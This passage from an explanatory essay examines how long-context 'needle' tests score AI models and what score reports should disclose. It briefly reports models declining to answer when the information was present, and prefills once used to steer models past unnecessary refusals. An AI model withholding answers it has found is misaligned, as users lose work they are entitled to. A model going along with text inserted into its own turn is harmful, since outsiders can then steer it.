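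Claude Opus 4.5 recognised these opposing insertions in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and never disowned text it had written. The closest parallel to Anthropic's line is an insertion at the start of the visible answer. In 28% of those trials, the model recognised that it had not written the text but went along with it. In another 12%, it moved back towards its own preference without recognising the insertion.

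Anthropic's line doesn't take a position on any question, so a model has less reason to resist it, and the 98% score suggests that Claude 2.1 rarely did. A newer model might complete the line and then decline to use a needle it distrusted. A low score would then again not distinguish poor recall from unwillingness to answer, even with the prefill.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says the company's newest models, including the current Claude Fable 5.2, reject prefills, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them in its original form. The guide says developers used prefills to avoid unnecessary refusals, among other things, but that clear instructions should now be enough because newer models are better at judging when to refuse. For long documents, it still advises developers to ask for relevant quotations first.

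## What should a long-context score measure and disclose?

Claude 2.1 scored 27% on the sandwich question with one prompt and 98% with another. Anyone comparing it with a rival model therefore had to choose a prompt first, and the right choice depends on what the score is for.

### One prompt for every model, or the best for each

A common prompt helps in ranking models because differences in score then reflect the models rather than the effort put into each prompt. In *Needle Threading*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2024) gave 17 models the same basic prompt without tailoring it to any of them. Scores from a common prompt are also closer to what ordinary users get, since few of them would think to write the first words of the model's answer. A ranking that used Anthropic's line would have been especially unfair in 2023, because OpenAI's chat format did not accept prefills.

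Any choice of wording can favor some models over others. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models about 128,000 tokens of random strings and asked for a run of five that met certain conditions. They asked for any such run in one version and all such runs in another. Each text contained exactly one, so the correct answer was the same. Most models did much worse when asked for all, but Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. Testers who each used only one of these wordings could easily have ranked the models differently. Using several wordings and reporting the spread of scores would reduce this problem.

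A score obtained with the best prompt is more useful to a developer who will write one prompt and run it thousands of times. Companies still expect developers to tune prompts to the model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, is a guide to habits specific to that model and its sibling, Mythos 5.2. A common prompt that suited older models may also handicap newer ones. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes advice that prompts written for earlier models are often "too prescriptive" for Fable.

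A company looking for its best prompt may tune it to the test. Anthropic studied Claude 2.1's failures on the sandwich sentence and then reported 98% on the same sentence. Choosing the prompt on one set of needles and scoring it on another would have been better, and Anthropic's later test with 30 needles came much closer to this. A comparison between companies should lead with the common-prompt score and give the best-prompt score beside it. A gap as large as 71 points is useful to a buyer because it shows how much the score depends on knowing the right wording.

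Testers did not always disclose their choice of prompt prominently. *LongAlign* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2024) used a needle test to compare differently trained versions of ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, at lengths from 1,000 to 60,000 tokens. The main text describes the task and links to Kamradt's code, but only an appendix includes the full query. It ended with Anthropic's line, which Anthropic had published less than two months earlier, and asked for the "best" thing to do, which matched the needle. All the versions received the same prompt, so the comparison among them is fair, but their chart and Kamradt's show results from two different tests.

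### What a needle test can catch

A needle test is easy to build because a script can generate thousands of trials from public essays, and nobody has to read the documents or write reference answers. The tester controls exactly where the evidence appears, so a chart can show the lengths and depths at which a model fails. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a test based on books, acknowledges this advantage but calls the method a poor proxy for real tasks. It works well as a minimum check, because a model that cannot report one plain sentence needs a different prompt, a shorter text or a replacement.

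A developer learns much less from a pass than from a failure. Jain and Velingker call needle tasks "notoriously local", because a model that has found the needle can ignore everything else. Someone checking whether two clauses of a contract conflict needs the model to find both and compare them.

Roberts and colleagues measured how quickly performance drops when a task needs several steps. They began with key-value retrieval, which Kamradt had suggested as a more rigorous test. Each model had to find the partner of a given string in a long list of random pairs, where nothing looks out of place. Most of the 17 models became less accurate as the list grew, but GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was perfect throughout. The researchers then made each answer the key to another pair, in chains of up to 25 steps. Average accuracy was far lower, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell almost to zero on longer lists.

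### Sorting chapters and choosing answers

*Ada-LEval* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of harder tasks that included Claude 2.1. In one task, models had to put four shuffled passages from a book back in order. In a second, they received a programming question from the website Stack Overflow with many candidate answers, and had to pick the one that the asker had accepted. The table gives the percentage correct on the longest texts, and includes the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo that Kamradt had tested.

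| Task | Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | Claude 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Random guessing | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Choosing the answer | GPT-4 Turbo | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| | Claude 2.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Random guessing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In Kamradt's test, GPT-4 Turbo's recall held up to about 73,000 tokens, but in this test it chose no accepted answers at 64,000. A model can therefore score well on a needle test and still fail completely on a task that requires weighing the whole text.

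The comparison between the two models is weaker. To limit costs, Wang and colleagues used only 50 samples per setting, so scores of 16% and 4% represent eight correct answers and two, a difference that chance could explain. A model that scored zero in 50 could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%. At 64,000 tokens and above, the second task was too hard for both models, so it could not show which was better.

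Claude 2.1's sorting results are also odd because it got none of 150 trials right across the three lengths, when guessing would have produced about six. On shorter texts, its predecessor Claude 2 had copied the sample answer from the prompt in at least 95% of sorting trials. The researchers give no such figure for Claude 2.1, but if it often did the same, its zeros are weak evidence of how well it understood the passages.

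### When matching words is enough

Kamradt's needle was also easy to find because it repeated most of the question. Nine of the ten words in "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" appear in the needle. If "most fun" replaces "best", eight of the eleven words do.

A language model can exploit this through attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model turns the current token into a list of numbers called a query, *q*, and each earlier token *i* into another list called a key, *k*ᵢ. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the results gives a matching score, *s*ᵢ, which the model rescales. The share of attention that token *i* receives is

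*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Repeated words tend to match strongly, so "San Francisco" in the question can lead the model to "San Francisco" in the needle. The model can then copy the words that follow, with little need to understand them.

The sum also explains why length can hurt. If one needle token scores *g* points above each of *N* other tokens, its share is exp(*g*) / (exp(*g*) + *N*), which shrinks as *N* grows.

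| Lead over the other tokens | Share of attention, *N* = 1,000 | Share of attention, *N* = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points (strong match) | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 10 points (weaker match) | 96% | 10% |

Real models combine many such calculations, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they show how two needles that look equally easy in a short text can differ greatly in difficulty in a long one. *UNREAL* (2026) found that similar passages do more harm than random filler, which may be because a passage that nearly matches the question adds a large term to the sum.

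*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the words that the question and the needle share. In one pair, the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. The only word in common is "to", so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. On average, about 7% of the words in *NoLiMa*'s questions appear in the needle, compared with about 90% in Kamradt's test.

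GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 87.6% to 29.8%, though it had averaged 99.7% at 200,000 tokens on Anthropic's own needle test. When Modarressi and colleagues repeated the needle's words in the question, a Llama model that had done poorly without them stayed nearly perfect at 32,000 tokens.

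One objection is that the test mixes knowledge with recall, since 72.4% of the pairs require outside knowledge. That could lower a model's scores at every length, but it does not explain why GPT-4o answered almost every question correctly in short texts and far fewer in long ones. Small models still show the same pattern. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000 on NoLiMa, but only from 86.4% to 77.0% on a more conventional question-answering task.

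### Context Rot

The objection about outside knowledge comes from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models on needles that resembled the question to varying degrees. Chroma kept each question and needle fixed while adding irrelevant text, testing eight text lengths and eleven needle depths. The stronger models handled even the loosely related pairs in short texts. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for those pairs than for the closely related ones. Needle depth made no notable difference, unlike in Kamradt's test.

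Chroma then added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but do not answer the question. If the question asked for a college classmate's best writing advice, a distractor might give a professor's. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models invented answers least often, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that no answer could be found. GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often. A plain recall score would count a wrong answer and a failure to find one equally as misses, although a wrong answer is usually worse for the user.

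The same caution appeared in a test on chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens. When a user asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. This closely resembles Claude 2.1's reply about San Francisco, and in both cases it is unclear whether the model missed the information or found it but did not rely on it.

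However, an out-of-place needle did not generally lower these newer models' scores. In Paul Graham's essays, they did significantly better with needles about search technology than with needles about writing, which blended in. In a haystack of research papers, the needle's topic made little difference. Chroma rightly says that two topics are too few for a general rule, but the result suggests that Anthropic's explanation applies only to Claude 2.1 and perhaps closely related models.

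Chroma sells a search database, which its customers need less if models can read everything at once. Its finding that longer inputs hurt performance is still credible, because it published its code and the NoLiMa results point the same way. But that finding does not show that a search tool would do better. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found that search often returned one relevant passage but missed others needed to answer the question. Their trial does not settle which approach is better either, because it used only 50 questions and the search tool searched a much larger collection than the models that read whole articles.

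### Full marks a third of the way through

A single model can also keep improving after its needle score reaches 100%. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on 200 billion tokens to extend its context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model's score on Kamradt's San Francisco needle was nearly perfect after 20 billion training tokens and stayed at 100% beyond 50 billion.

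The researchers also gave the model the correct answer and measured how probable it found each token. They summarised this as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln P(*a*ᵢ | *x*, *a*₁ … *a*ᵢ₋₁))

Here *x* is the text with the question, and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the answer's tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every answer token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity kept falling until about 150 billion tokens into training, three times as long as the needle score kept changing.

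To see whether this mattered in practice, they briefly trained saved versions of the model to follow instructions and ran three long-context benchmarks. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the benchmark results. The perplexity figures are negative because lower perplexity is better.

| Benchmark | Needle score | Needle perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| RULER (question answering) | 0.86 | −0.91 |
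| MRCR (finding one of several similar requests) | 0.89 | −0.92 |
| LongBio (facts in biographies) | 0.50 | −0.63 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.82 |

Perplexity was a slightly better guide on all three. But all these measures improve with training, which raises every correlation, and the correlations come from a single model. The stronger evidence is that RULER scores peaked at 100 billion tokens, well after the needle score had reached its maximum. An engineer who stopped training at the first perfect needle chart would have missed some of the improvement in RULER scores.

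### What developers report now

Anthropic's recent long-context reporting differs greatly from its 2023 tables. When it launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Fable "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks. As evidence, it cited the card game Slay the Spire, in which keeping notes in files improved Fable's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. The game is a more realistic test of sustained work, but it does not show how reliably the model finds a fact at a given context length.

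The system card, the technical report that accompanied the launch, did give scores by length. According to Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, they came from GraphWalks, a test OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt lists the links in a large network, and the model has to trace them outwards from a starting point. The score, F1, falls when the model leaves out correct points or adds wrong ones. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million, against 85.9 and 68.1 for Opus 4.8. The wiki jc-aiwiki adds that the Mythos results are averages of five trials at the model's maximum effort setting, so a user on a lower setting may get worse results.

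GraphWalks has a flaw that Kamradt's test did not. Chroma points out that a longer text means a larger network, which makes the task harder. The drop of nearly 12 points for Mythos therefore cannot be attributed to length alone.

Google and OpenAI had also moved beyond single-needle tests. Google introduced MRCR with Gemini 1.5 in 2024, and OpenAI released its own version in 2025. The model reads a long conversation containing several similar requests, such as poems on different topics, and has to reproduce the reply to one of them. This is still a retrieval task, but the text contains many near matches. Harder tests can also become saturated. Jain and Velingker judge many existing ones saturated or not robust, and found that leading models did well on several of the simpler tasks in their own test until they made those tasks harder.

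### What a report should disclose

Anyone reporting a long-context score should first disclose the exact prompt, including any words placed in the model's turn, and any effort setting. Kamradt's readers had to work out from other people's posts that his question probably said "most fun" while the needle said "best". Banerjee and colleagues print their prompts in full, which is easy to do.

A report should also give the number of trials per cell. Kamradt probably ran one. Even with ten, a model with 90% recall would get a perfect score in a cell about a third of the time. A coarser grid allows more trials per cell at the same cost, since 49 cells with 25 trials each take the same 1,225 prompts as Kamradt's 1,225 cells with one. Limiting the number of prompts matters at current window sizes. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic's *Introducing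 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices it at $8 per million. At an average of half a million tokens each, 1,225 prompts would cost about $4,900.

A score should come with enough detail about the marking to show what counts as a miss. In Kamradt's test, GPT-4's marks did not show how Claude 2.1 had failed. Chroma checked the judge model in its chat-history test against human markers and reported more than 99% agreement. Banerjee and colleagues ask the model for the line numbers that support its answer and mark those separately. If Claude 2.1 had cited the line about the sandwich but declined to recommend one, there would have been much less dispute about whether it had found the line. However, asking for citations can itself change how well a model answers.

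A long-context score should be reported alongside results from the same test with the needle removed. Without those results, nobody could tell how often the line Anthropic added to the prompt led the model to invent answers. The prompt should also let the model say that the answer is missing, as Banerjee and colleagues do by accepting "NA".

Finally, reports should give scores for each length and list the depths tested. Anthropic's headline figures of 27% and 98% don't show where the misses fell, and Kamradt's unevenly spaced depths would have distorted any average. Reports should also give lengths in characters or words as well as tokens. Roberts and colleagues found that, on lists of random strings, a million Gemini 1.5 Flash tokens held only as much text as about 700,000 GPT-4o tokens. Modarressi and colleagues also report an effective length, the longest text on which a model keeps at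 least 85% of its short-text score. It was 4,000 tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a 200,000-token window.
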